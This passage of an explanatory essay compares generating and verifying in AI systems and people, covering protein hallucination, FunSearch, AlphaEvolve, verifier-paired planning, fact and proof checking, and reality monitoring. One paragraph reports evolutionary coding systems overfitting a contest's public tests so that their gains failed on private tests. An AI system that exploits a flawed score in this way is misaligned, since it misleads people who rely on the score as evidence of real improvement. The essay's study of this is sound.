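Here p(d) is the network's probability for distance d, and q(d) is the background probability. Suppose there are four possible distances and the background gives each 0.25. If the network also gives each 0.25, D is 0. If it gives one distance 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, D is about 1.22. The program kept every change that raised D and occasionally one that lowered it, which helped it avoid getting stuck. After about 20,000 steps, almost all the predictions were at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

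The measure rewards confidence, whether or not the prediction is right. Because this check is internal, using it alone could have produced sequences that scored well only because of the network's mistakes. Anishchenko and colleagues produced 2,000 designs this way and chose 129 for further testing. They first simulated how these would fold using Rosetta, a physics-based program that had played no part in the design. For 82 of the 129, the simulation settled close to the predicted shape.

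As an external check, the researchers made the 129 proteins in bacteria. Of these, 27 (21 per cent) could be purified in a well-behaved form and gave optical measurements consistent with the design. They determined the detailed structures of three, one of them after altering its surface, and all three closely resembled the predictions. The sequences were unrelated to those of known proteins, so the network had not simply reproduced its training data.

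It is easier to design a protein that folds than one that does a particular job. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* describes luciferases, enzymes that produce light, designed with a related method. The team tested 7,648 designs in bacteria, and only three worked, according to The Scientist's *Now AI Can Be Used to Design New Proteins*. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, researchers used network hallucination to build a much smaller version of an enzyme that breaks down sugars. The new proteins were stable and easy to make, but showed no measurable activity. The design loop had selected for the properties its tests measured, and those tests did not cover the chemical reaction.

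### FunSearch

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, an early system that made new mathematical discoveries with a language model. It paired Codey, a model now long out of date, with an automatic evaluator, which they described as a guard against the model's "confabulations".

Their best-known result concerns cap sets. Take lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and add them digit by digit, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. If 22 were included, the collection would no longer be a cap set, because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 33, which becomes 00. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n.

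For n = 8, there are far too many possibilities to search one by one, but checking a proposed answer is quick. Any two lists determine the only third list that could complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can check a set of 512 lists by going through its 130,816 pairs.

FunSearch worked as follows:

1. People wrote the evaluator and the outline of a program that built a cap set by adding lists one at a time in order of priority.
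2. The language model received two earlier versions of the function that assigned the priorities, and wrote a new version.
3. The evaluator ran the program. It discarded programs that failed or took too long, and scored the rest by the size of their cap sets.
4. The system stored the scored programs and favoured the better ones when it chose examples for later prompts.

To keep the programs varied, the system divided them into separate groups called islands. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from one of the others.

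The results took about a million samples from the model. For n = 8, four of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512, beating the previous record of 496. The cap set is as reliable as the check it passed, regardless of the quality of the samples. On a related problem, people noticed a symmetry in one of the successful programs and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which gave a better result than the unrestricted search.

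A graded score made the search easier than a "right" or "wrong" would have. In the birthday example, if the registry also indicated whether the true date was earlier or later, a program could halve the remaining dates with each guess and would need at most nine guesses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to score a partly successful proof.

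### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, can improve longer programs than FunSearch could. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that "mimics natural selection". A language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that, of more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. The improvements are better evidence of discovery than the matches, since a matching construction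 may have been in the model's training text.

These percentages count problems rather than candidates, and the best evidence on candidates comes from similar systems. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. Each run lasted 100 rounds. They traced the best program in each run back through its earlier versions. The typical chain had six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests, so most of the programs contributed nothing to the best one.

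Some of this waste was avoidable. About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the searches were exact copies of lines that the same search had already deleted. The most common change was to adjust numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Natural selection is wasteful too, but a search that keeps adding back what it has rejected only partly meets Campbell's third requirement, preserving what selection has found.

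Other groups have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says applications now extend to electricity grids, but this is the developer's own account.

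The newest systems leave more of the search to the model. In AlphaEvolve, people design the procedure for choosing which programs to alter, and the model only proposes changes. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets a coding agent, a model that can run programs and read files, direct the search. It also periodically clears the agent's working memory, partly to help it find new ideas. The system still selects among candidates, but the model that proposes them also makes some of the decisions about where to search.

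### Pairing models with external verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, wants to use the same division of labour for planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot reliably plan or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting candidates. In their design, a model proposes a plan and several separate programs, called critics, examine it. One might simulate each step to see whether it is possible, while another checks the budget. The system sends any problems they find back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes every check.

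Critics of this kind can guarantee that an accepted plan obeys the rules they check, but not rules that nobody wrote down. People still have to describe the task accurately. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow critics for matters such as style, which a language model may judge, but these critics offer no guarantee.

The evidence shows how much the method depends on its generator. In a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, a model working with an external checker solved 82 per cent of problems within 15 rounds. When researchers disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, the figure was about 10 per cent. The checker worked equally well on both versions, but the model rarely proposed a correct solution to the disguised one. These results come from 2023 models, so they do not show how well current models plan.

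The statistician Andrew Gelman drew a similar distinction between generating and checking from everyday use of chatbots. His *Generate but verify* discusses the economist Gary Smith's remark that people who know an answer don't need a chatbot and people who don't know it can't trust one. Bob Carpenter, who uses chatbots to write code, objected that he often can't remember a command but can tell whether it works when he sees it. Gelman concluded that chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying, and that scandals over invented references happen when people use chatbots to generate text and nobody verifies it.

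### How much of the intelligence lies in the proposals

The main objection to the view is that good generators are far from blind. If selection did most of the work, a random generator with a good test should succeed eventually, and in practice it almost never would. When each candidate has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n candidates passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses this formula to estimate how many candidates are needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Its first two rows come from *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, which compares network hallucination with an older design method on a simpler problem.

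| Candidates | Test | Share that passed | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-shaped proteins from network hallucination | Computer predictions of folding | 73.84% | 3 |
| Simpler proteins from the older method | Computer predictions of folding | 0.39% | 766 |
| Anishchenko and colleagues' designs | Laboratory tests of folding | 21% | 13 |
| Designed luciferases | Light production in bacteria | 0.04% | about 7,600 |

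The last row also reflects a harder test, but the first two suggest how much a better generator can save. Designs from one method may share faults. If they do, the candidates are not independent and the true numbers are higher.

FunSearch offers some evidence on the other side. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought their model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, working programs with an occasional interesting idea. The results did not depend much on which language model they used. But the model had still learned from a vast amount of human code, and they expected its suggestions to be more effective than the random changes made by older evolutionary programs.

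Elaborate selection may also get too much credit. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others in which simple methods matched complicated evolutionary ones. This weakens the case for islands and family trees of programs, but selection is still needed because even the simplest method has to score its programs to find the best.

Campbell would reply that a good generator contains the results of past selection. This fits the chess player, and it partly fits language models, which learn from texts that people have chosen to write, correct and keep. But pretraining calculates in which direction to adjust each of the model's internal numbers, rather than trying random changes and keeping the good ones, so it is not blind in Campbell's sense. His theory therefore describes the search around the model better than it describes how the model learned.

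### Whether an untested candidate is a confabulation

A second objection is to the word "confabulation". A person who confabulates believes what they claim, but a program that tries a random amino acid claims nothing, and neither does a mathematician who writes "suppose x is even" to see what follows. Calling these confabulations makes the thesis that intelligence needs confabulation look more surprising than it is, because most people would accept that intelligence needs ideas that may turn out to be wrong.

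Bown makes a similar point in response to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had defended hallucinations as part of the creativity of GPT models. Bown argues that people can be creative without getting their facts wrong. He also describes a supermarket app that suggested recipes based on customers' shopping, including one for an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas. The recipe would have done no harm in a list awaiting review, but the app recommended it as a refreshing drink.

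Defenders of the word "confabulation" can answer that whether a text is a confabulation depends on how the surrounding system uses it. A chatbot that presents a made-up line of code as working has produced a falsehood, but the same line is only a candidate when FunSearch runs it. This is a fair account of what goes wrong in chatbots, but defenders who give it concede the objection, because it means that the discovery systems succeed by using the model's output as something other than an answer.

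"Unfounded" is also too strong a word for some of the best examples. The hallucinated proteins began as random sequences, but the network that guided their design had been trained on thousands of real proteins. This training gave the designs some basis, though not enough to show that any particular one would fold.

### Fields without a cheap test

The three cases come from fields in which a computer or a laboratory can reject large numbers of candidates. A historian can compare a new explanation for the fall of Rome with documents, but cannot rerun the fifth century to test it. Someone choosing a career can try very few options. People still select through argument and experience in such fields, but this is slow and may keep false ideas that many people find attractive.

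Designing a test can take a lot of work even when running it takes little. The AlphaEvolve users studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) were experts, and they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify by looking at unsatisfactory results.

A search can also exploit a poor test. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a contest's public tests and ran them on the private tests that decided the ranking. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were scored on, meaning that their gains on those problems did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite improving on the public ones. When the score rewards the wrong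 thing, more variation does not help and gives the search more chances to find a flaw in the test.

Testing can become faster, however. Anishchenko and colleagues tested 129 proteins in 2021. *Stable de novo protein design via joint conformational landscape and sequence optimization* analysed stability measurements for 20,668 designed sequences, obtained with a method that tests many small proteins at once. A faster instrument may make generate-and-test practical in a field that seems unsuited to it, though no instrument will measure every quality people care about.

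For much everyday work, the only test is a person reading the result, and Gelman's readers disagreed about how much effort that takes. One asks Claude for database queries, which are usually wrong but laid out so clearly that he can quickly spot the errors. Another finds that carefully checking reasonable-sounding text is much more work than writing it, and that a subtle bug is usually harder to catch than the code was to write.

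## Whether checking is easier than generating

The four views disagree about whether checking is a separate and easier ability than generating, and whether a mind can apply it to its own output. If confabulation is a failure of checking, then checking must be able to fail while generation continues. If intelligence is generation combined with selection, then checking an answer must take less work than finding one, since otherwise a search saves nothing. On the guessing view, a model may have enough information to doubt an answer but give it anyway because grading rewards it. If every output is a construction, then a judgement about an answer is also a construction, and it isn't obvious why it should be more reliable than the answer.

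### Three kinds of gap

A system's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it checks answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides such gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones.

For factual questions, the gap between generating and checking is the difference between recall and recognition. Answering "What is the capital of France?" requires recalling the name, while "Is Paris the capital of France?" requires only recognizing it. The second question also has a much simpler answer for a language model, because "yes" or "no" takes one token and a name may take several.

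Finding a solution can take more computation than checking one. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If she tries the prime numbers in order, 22 of them fail before she reaches 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Someone who is given 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to check them. The best-known class of such problems consists of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these have no quick method of solution, but nobody has proved it (the question is known as P versus NP). Davidson and colleagues write that finding is provably harder than checking for many problems, which is too strong for this class.

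People who can recognise great prose but can't write it have an aesthetic gap between checking and generating. There is no agreed way to measure whose judgement of prose is right, so most of the evidence concerns factual and computational gaps.

Checking can also be harder than generating. Naming a prime number is easy (7, for example), but deciding whether 8,051 is prime takes work. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain the difference by the number of right answers. If a question has only one, a perfect generator is also a perfect checker, because it can produce the answer and compare. But a system can produce one of many right answers without being able to tell whether a different answer is also right.

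They also consider a generator that draws outputs at random until a perfect checker accepts one. On average it needs

(number of possible outputs) / (number of correct outputs)

attempts. With one right birthday among 365 dates, that is 365 attempts if dates can repeat. If half of all outputs are correct, it is two. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit but its edge may be no easier to describe.

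### Recall and recognition in people

People usually recognise more than they can recall. In *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces* (1975), Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger tested 392 former high school students who had graduated between a few months and nearly 50 years earlier. They could pick a classmate's portrait from a set of five about 90 per cent of the time, even some 35 years after leaving school, but they did much worse at listing their classmates' names from memory. Guessing accounts for a little of the difference, since a random choice among five portraits is right one time in five.

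People also make errors when recognising words. Roediger and McDermott's students wrongly accepted 81 per cent of the related words that had been left off their lists, so a test that counts only correct acceptances overstates how well people check.

People can even fail to recognise a right answer they have just generated, though they can recall it when given a different cue. In *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973), Tulving and Thomson had people study 24 words, each next to a weakly related one, such as "chair" next to "glue". The participants later saw strongly related words, such as "table", and wrote down what came to mind, which often included studied words such as "chair". They then marked any words they remembered from the study list, but identified only about 24 per cent of the studied words they had written. When given the original cues, such as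 "glue", they recalled 63 per cent of the list.

Tulving and Thomson designed the task to produce this failure, so it is an exception to the usual pattern, but it shows that recognition is not simply recall with a lower threshold. Many psychologists explain such results with theories in which recall and recognition depend on partly different processes. Davidson and colleagues use those theories as a model for the factual gap in machines.

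### Teaching models invented facts

Psychologists control what people study in a memory experiment, but outsiders can't tell how often a given fact appeared in a leading model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science and society. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten versions of each fact with the help of language models, then trained eight open models on the resulting 1,500 sentences. They used two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

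After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models for the cure, and separately asked whether Hoibalbali or a wrong candidate was the cure. They asked the yes-or-no questions in two forms, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model gained nothing by agreeing with everything. They also asked about real diseases, such as malaria, to check that the models had not associated Hoibalbali with every illness.

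All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a time, a model could judge candidates well above chance but almost never produced the right name. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The models' average loss on the training text could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer tracking only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

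The researchers then trained the models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers. Their ability to verify those answers declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, particularly in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts. Similarly, the former students in Bahrick's study could recognize their classmates' faces for longer than they could list their names.

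In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues gave each fact a new answer and rewrote all its training sentences to match. The models soon generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The training text didn't include a statement that the old answer had become false, and news reports of a change usually don't include one either. A check in this state is of little use for selection, because it accepts two answers that exclude each other.

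The experiments are good evidence that generating and verifying a fact can change separately, since the same sentences affected the two abilities differently. They are weaker evidence for a separate faculty of checking, because a model that had learned only that the cure began with "Hoi" could reject most wrong names and still be unable to produce the right one. Verification may come first only because it needs less information. The researchers also added the facts late in training, in short, clear sentences, whereas a model in pretraining meets most facts in longer and messier text.

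### Facts in leading models

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training of commercial models, so they tested them on public records from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models generated and verified the best-covered facts well, but did neither reliably for the oldest and least-covered ones. For facts in between, they verified better than they generated.

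Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 got 50 per cent of scores from this period right when asked for them directly. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the true ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. If it judges Alice's and Bob's scores independently, it can accept both, reject both, accept only Alice's, or accept only Bob's.

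| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When GPT 5.4 accepts exactly one of the scores, that score is the true one about 97 per cent of the time. But in more than a quarter of disputes, the model accepts both or neither, which leaves Alice and Bob's disagreement unresolved.

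Part of any such gap comes from guessing. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but can't produce a basketball score. Imagine a model that can verify only the facts it can also generate, and tosses a coin for the rest. If it can generate a share k of the facts, its score on an equal mix of true and false statements will be

k + (1 − k)/2

For the 2013 games, k is 0.5 and the formula gives 75 per cent. GPT 5.4 averaged 84 per cent, so it verified some scores that it could not generate. But averaged over all three subjects and all years, the published results are close to what the coin-tossing model would achieve.

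| Model | Generated correctly | Verified correctly | Expected from coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The averages may hide real gaps for some years and subjects, as they do for the 2013 games. Still, they weaken the paper's conclusion that distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) widens the gap. The measured gap grows from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 33 in GPT 5.4 mini, but guessing by coin toss alone would have widened it slightly more. Davidson and colleagues define a measure that corrects for guessing but don't use it in this comparison.

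More reasoning before the answer did not help the models recall facts, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept a statement, whether true or false. At medium reasoning effort, it accepted 90 per cent of true statements, up from 82 at low effort, and rejected 61 per cent of false ones, down from 64. GPT 5.4 mini rejected 43 per cent of false statements, down from 54. None of the models declined to answer a yes-or-no question, although several often declined when they had to produce the answer themselves.

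The researchers used the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs as a natural version of their updating experiment. Models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held the same position in a nearby week than if it was another song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for the weeks just before and after.

People can check one model's answer by asking another, but the two may share errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2 per cent of cases, 2.3 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They did the same with false share prices in 3 per cent of cases, 3.3 times the expected rate. The models may have learned the same falsehoods, or some facts may be poorly covered and therefore hard for any model. Either way, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

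### Finding mistakes in mathematical proofs

A proof is harder to check than a pair of factors, because each step may depend on all the earlier ones. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them step by step. Human experts, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours grading 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. Of the 1,860 steps, 58 per cent were correct.

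The researchers had 29 models check these solutions and scored each model on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of wrong steps it rejected. A model that approves every step scores 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored 86.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 about 71 and the older GPT-4.1 56.

Weak checkers failed by approving almost everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about an equation but proved it only for a single value. The human graders noticed the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning it.

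Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own work, and compared the share of steps each model got right with the share it then judged correctly. The second share was higher for nearly all problems, and they conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. The solver's score is easy to match, however. If six of the ten steps in a solution are right, a checker that approves all ten also scores six, without finding any errors. A checker scores higher than the solver if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

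Whole solutions provide better evidence of a gap between generating and checking. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72, but it distinguished fully correct solutions from flawed ones with a balanced accuracy of about 78 per cent.

Checking still depends partly on the ability to solve. The checkers that were better at mathematics were generally better at checking, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some minimum skill at solving. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the difficulty of a problem mainly affects whether a checker recognises a correct solution. Stronger generators make fewer errors, but the paper reports that their errors are harder to find. In *Hard2Verify*, too, Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch.

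OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B scored substantially higher at judging solutions when it reasoned for longer about each one. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgements hardly improved its score.

### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite pattern in *The Generative AI Paradox*, arguing that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then said that they had sketched only one.

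One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 collections of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation, summarising an article and answering questions about everyday life. In the generating version of each task, the model wrote a response and people judged whether it was acceptable. In the judging version, the model had to choose the right response from several options. On ten of the 13, at least one of the models did better than people at generating and worse than people at judging, and on seven, both models did.

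GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the wrong options were about something else, but did so only 19 per cent of the time when they contained subtle errors. People's accuracy stayed high in both conditions.

The paradox holds when a model generates as well as a person but judges worse than that person, even if the model judges better than it generates. This happened with images. The models were worse than people at matching pictures to descriptions, but their accuracy at producing suitable pictures was lower still.

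The evidence about people was also limited. The study's participants did not write responses, and their "generation" score came from answers already in the datasets, mostly written by other people. West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Tulving and Thomson's participants failed to recognise studied words they had just written down, which is a reason for caution about that assumption, though remembering a word's source is different from understanding a story.

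Later tests had mixed results. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) used trivia questions and found that models were worse at judging answers than at giving them, and *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) found little advantage in having models choose among their own answers. The review of related work in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that most studies find verification easier. It also cites an exception from software testing, where models were better at writing the part of a test that defines a correct result than at judging whether such definitions were right.

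Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure judging. Chandak and colleagues compared three tasks using the same questions. Models did far better at picking the right answer from a list than at producing it without one. But when they had to judge each option separately as true or false, they did about as well as at producing the answer, and small models did worse.

The true-or-false task was scored strictly, with a model earning credit for a question only if it judged every option correctly. Some questions had ten options, so a model that judged each option correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, would earn credit on those questions only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Multiple choice is too lenient, because a model can pick the right answer without checking whether it fits the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers without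 seeing the questions, and it was right 41 per cent of the time on one popular test with ten options.

### Judging honesty

Most people find it easy to tell a lie but hard to detect one. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People judged 61 per cent of true statements honest but recognised only 47 per cent of lies. In a 2024 study comparing people with language models, Markowitz and the communication researcher Jeffrey Hancock also found that people performed near chance, at 50 to 53 per cent.

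Truth bias is the tendency to believe what others say, whether or not it is true. The models in Markowitz and Hancock's study had more of it than people did. Not all automatic judges have this bias. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), which cites their result, found none in its classifier, a different type of program.

The bias resembles the behaviour of the weak proof checkers, which also accepted nearly everything. Accepting nearly everything can be a sensible policy where most statements are true. If nine in ten people tell the truth, someone can believe everyone and be right 90 per cent of the time, but will never catch a liar. Overall accuracy can therefore be a very misleading measure of a check meant to reject falsehoods. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 had no such bias and rejected false scores more reliably than it accepted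 true ones.

A second judge does not always help. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that the more confident an AI system was that a statement was deceptive, the more people leaned towards believing the statement. One explanation is that people hesitate to call someone a liar without a reason they can see.

Honesty is an extreme case because the words alone may not contain enough information to show whether the speaker is lying. Better reasoning would not solve this, but outside evidence could. For example, a checker with access to a record could expose a false alibi at once.

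### How the findings fit the proof about valid generation

According to the Is-It-Valid theorem, if a calibrated model rarely generates errors, its probabilities must also separate valid statements from invalid ones. In this sense, generating is at least as hard as classifying. The experiments in "The Generative AI Paradox" test something different from what the theorem describes, so they don't contradict it, although they appear to.

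The theorem concerns models that match the whole range of valid text, but a model can produce an acceptable response without doing so. A program that answers "7" whenever someone asks for a prime number never makes a mistake, but a classifier based on its probabilities would label 11 and 13 invalid. The program is also badly calibrated, so the theorem sets no useful lower limit on its errors. Many tasks in the paradox experiments resemble naming a prime. A conversation has many acceptable continuations, and a model can write a safe one without being able to distinguish every acceptable reply from the unacceptable ones.

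The theorem's checker is a program that reads the model's probabilities, whereas West and colleagues asked the models questions. A model's probabilities can contain information that does not appear in its replies. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives an example using routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, a small model's probabilities accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones, but the model could not generate a single correct route.

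To see how this is possible, suppose a model at first gives every route a probability of one in a billion. Training doubles the probability of each correct route and halves that of each incorrect one. A program can then classify every route by comparing its probability before and after training, but the model still has only a two-in-a-billion chance of generating any particular correct route. The paper proves that learning to verify in this way never requires the probability of correct responses to grow by more than a constant factor.

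The theorem's test also differs in its false candidates, which it draws uniformly at random. For many tasks, most random errors are easy to reject. Subtle errors are much harder to reject, as GPT-4's results with news summaries show, so a model can do well on the theorem's test but badly on a test made up of subtle errors.

The results are therefore compatible, and whether checking is easier than generating depends on the task. Checking is most likely to be easier when there are few right answers and a decisive test, as with factors or the output of FunSearch's programs. It is least likely to be easier when many answers are acceptable and bad ones closely resemble good ones, as is often true of summaries, arguments and explanations. The view that intelligence combines generation with selection therefore fits tasks with few right answers and a decisive test better.

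### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies give people and models different questions, different false candidates and different scoring. Researchers could make a better comparison by teaching both the same invented facts and varying how often each fact appeared. They would ask for some facts directly and test others with true and false statements, so that one question did not give away the answer to another. The false statements would come from other participants' mistakes, which would keep them plausible. People and models could both answer "I don't know", and the scoring would correct for guessing.

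A study that tests whether the number of right answers explains the conflicting results should include some questions with one right answer and others with many. If the explanation is correct, both people and models should be better at checking answers than generating them when there is one right answer, and that advantage should shrink or reverse when there are many.

Checking may be easier than generating only because it needs less information. Researchers could test this by making it need more. Instead of answering yes or no, participants would pick the right name from two, then 20, then several hundred similar ones. If the gap between checking and generating closed as the list grew, there would be little reason to think that checking was a separate ability. The case for a separate ability would be stronger if the gap stayed, or if something changed one ability and not the other. Patients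 with frontal damage offer a test of the second possibility. If confabulation is a failure of checking, they should recall as many facts as equally amnesic patients without such damage, but accept more false statements.

The same design could test whether people and models can check their own output. Participants would judge some of their own earlier mistakes, mixed with equally plausible ones made by others, without being told which were their own. Participants who caught others' mistakes but accepted their own would be able to check content but would miss their own confabulations.

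## How well people check what their own minds produce

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have been testing how people check what their own minds produce. One basic check is deciding whether a memory comes from an event or from imagination. For example, someone who remembers locking the front door may only have thought about doing so.

### Telling the imagined from the real

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye named this check "reality monitoring" around 1980. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson traces her interest in it to experiments with short stories. In one, a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace just in time. Listeners were later likely to claim they had heard that the spy burned it, although they had not been told whether the fire was lit. Johnson accepted that people construct their memories but wondered what stops them from inventing far more than they do.

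Memories have no tag that marks them as real or imagined, as neuroscientist Jon Simons explains in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017). Johnson and Raye proposed that people infer a memory's origin from its contents. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. For example, a person unsure whether she locked the door might remember the cold key in her hand, which would suggest that she locked it, or remember telling herself not to forget, which would suggest that she only thought about it.

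People can often tell which ideas came from their own minds. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns saying words while others listened. Telling one's own words from a partner's was easier than telling two other people's words apart. It should be harder to recognize an idea as one's own when it came to mind without effort, because it then leaves fewer traces of having been produced. Johnson and her colleagues found that people were more often confused about the origin of their real dreams than of dreams they had deliberately made up. This may also explain why students falsely remembered hearing "sleep", which the other words on the list brought to mind with little effort.

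People also have to tell imagination from perception while an experience is happening. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. They mistook the pictures for their own mental images. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, studied the same question in about 270 people online. Each person had only one critical trial, because people who learn that real pictures may appear start to look for them.

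In one experiment, participants watched flickering visual noise and imagined tilted stripes in it. On the last trial, the researchers gradually added barely visible real stripes, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. When the tilts matched, 41 per cent of participants judged that the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent when the tilts differed. In the matching condition, participants who said "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than those who said "imagined" (2.16).

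Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a simple rule, in which a person judges an image to be real if

imagined signal + perceived signal > threshold

Suppose the threshold is 10, the faint stripes produce a signal of 7 and the imagined ones a signal of 4. If they match, the total is 11 and the stripes seem real. If they don't match, the signals don't combine, and 7 is too weak. The rule also predicts that imagery alone can cross the threshold if it is strong enough. In a second experiment, 339 people were shown no real stripes, and those who wrongly judged that they had seen some reported more vivid imagery than the rest (2.80 compared with 2.29). If people instead discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, as Perky's result suggests, matching stripes should have seemed real less often than non-matching ones.

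In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) searched for the combined signal in the brain. Their participants (26, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain*) looked for faint stripes while imagining stripes of the same or the opposite tilt. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual system, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception and predicted on which trials people would confuse the two. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that the researchers think another region, the anterior insula, compares this signal with the threshold. They have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what seems real, so the evidence that its activity causes the judgement is still indirect.

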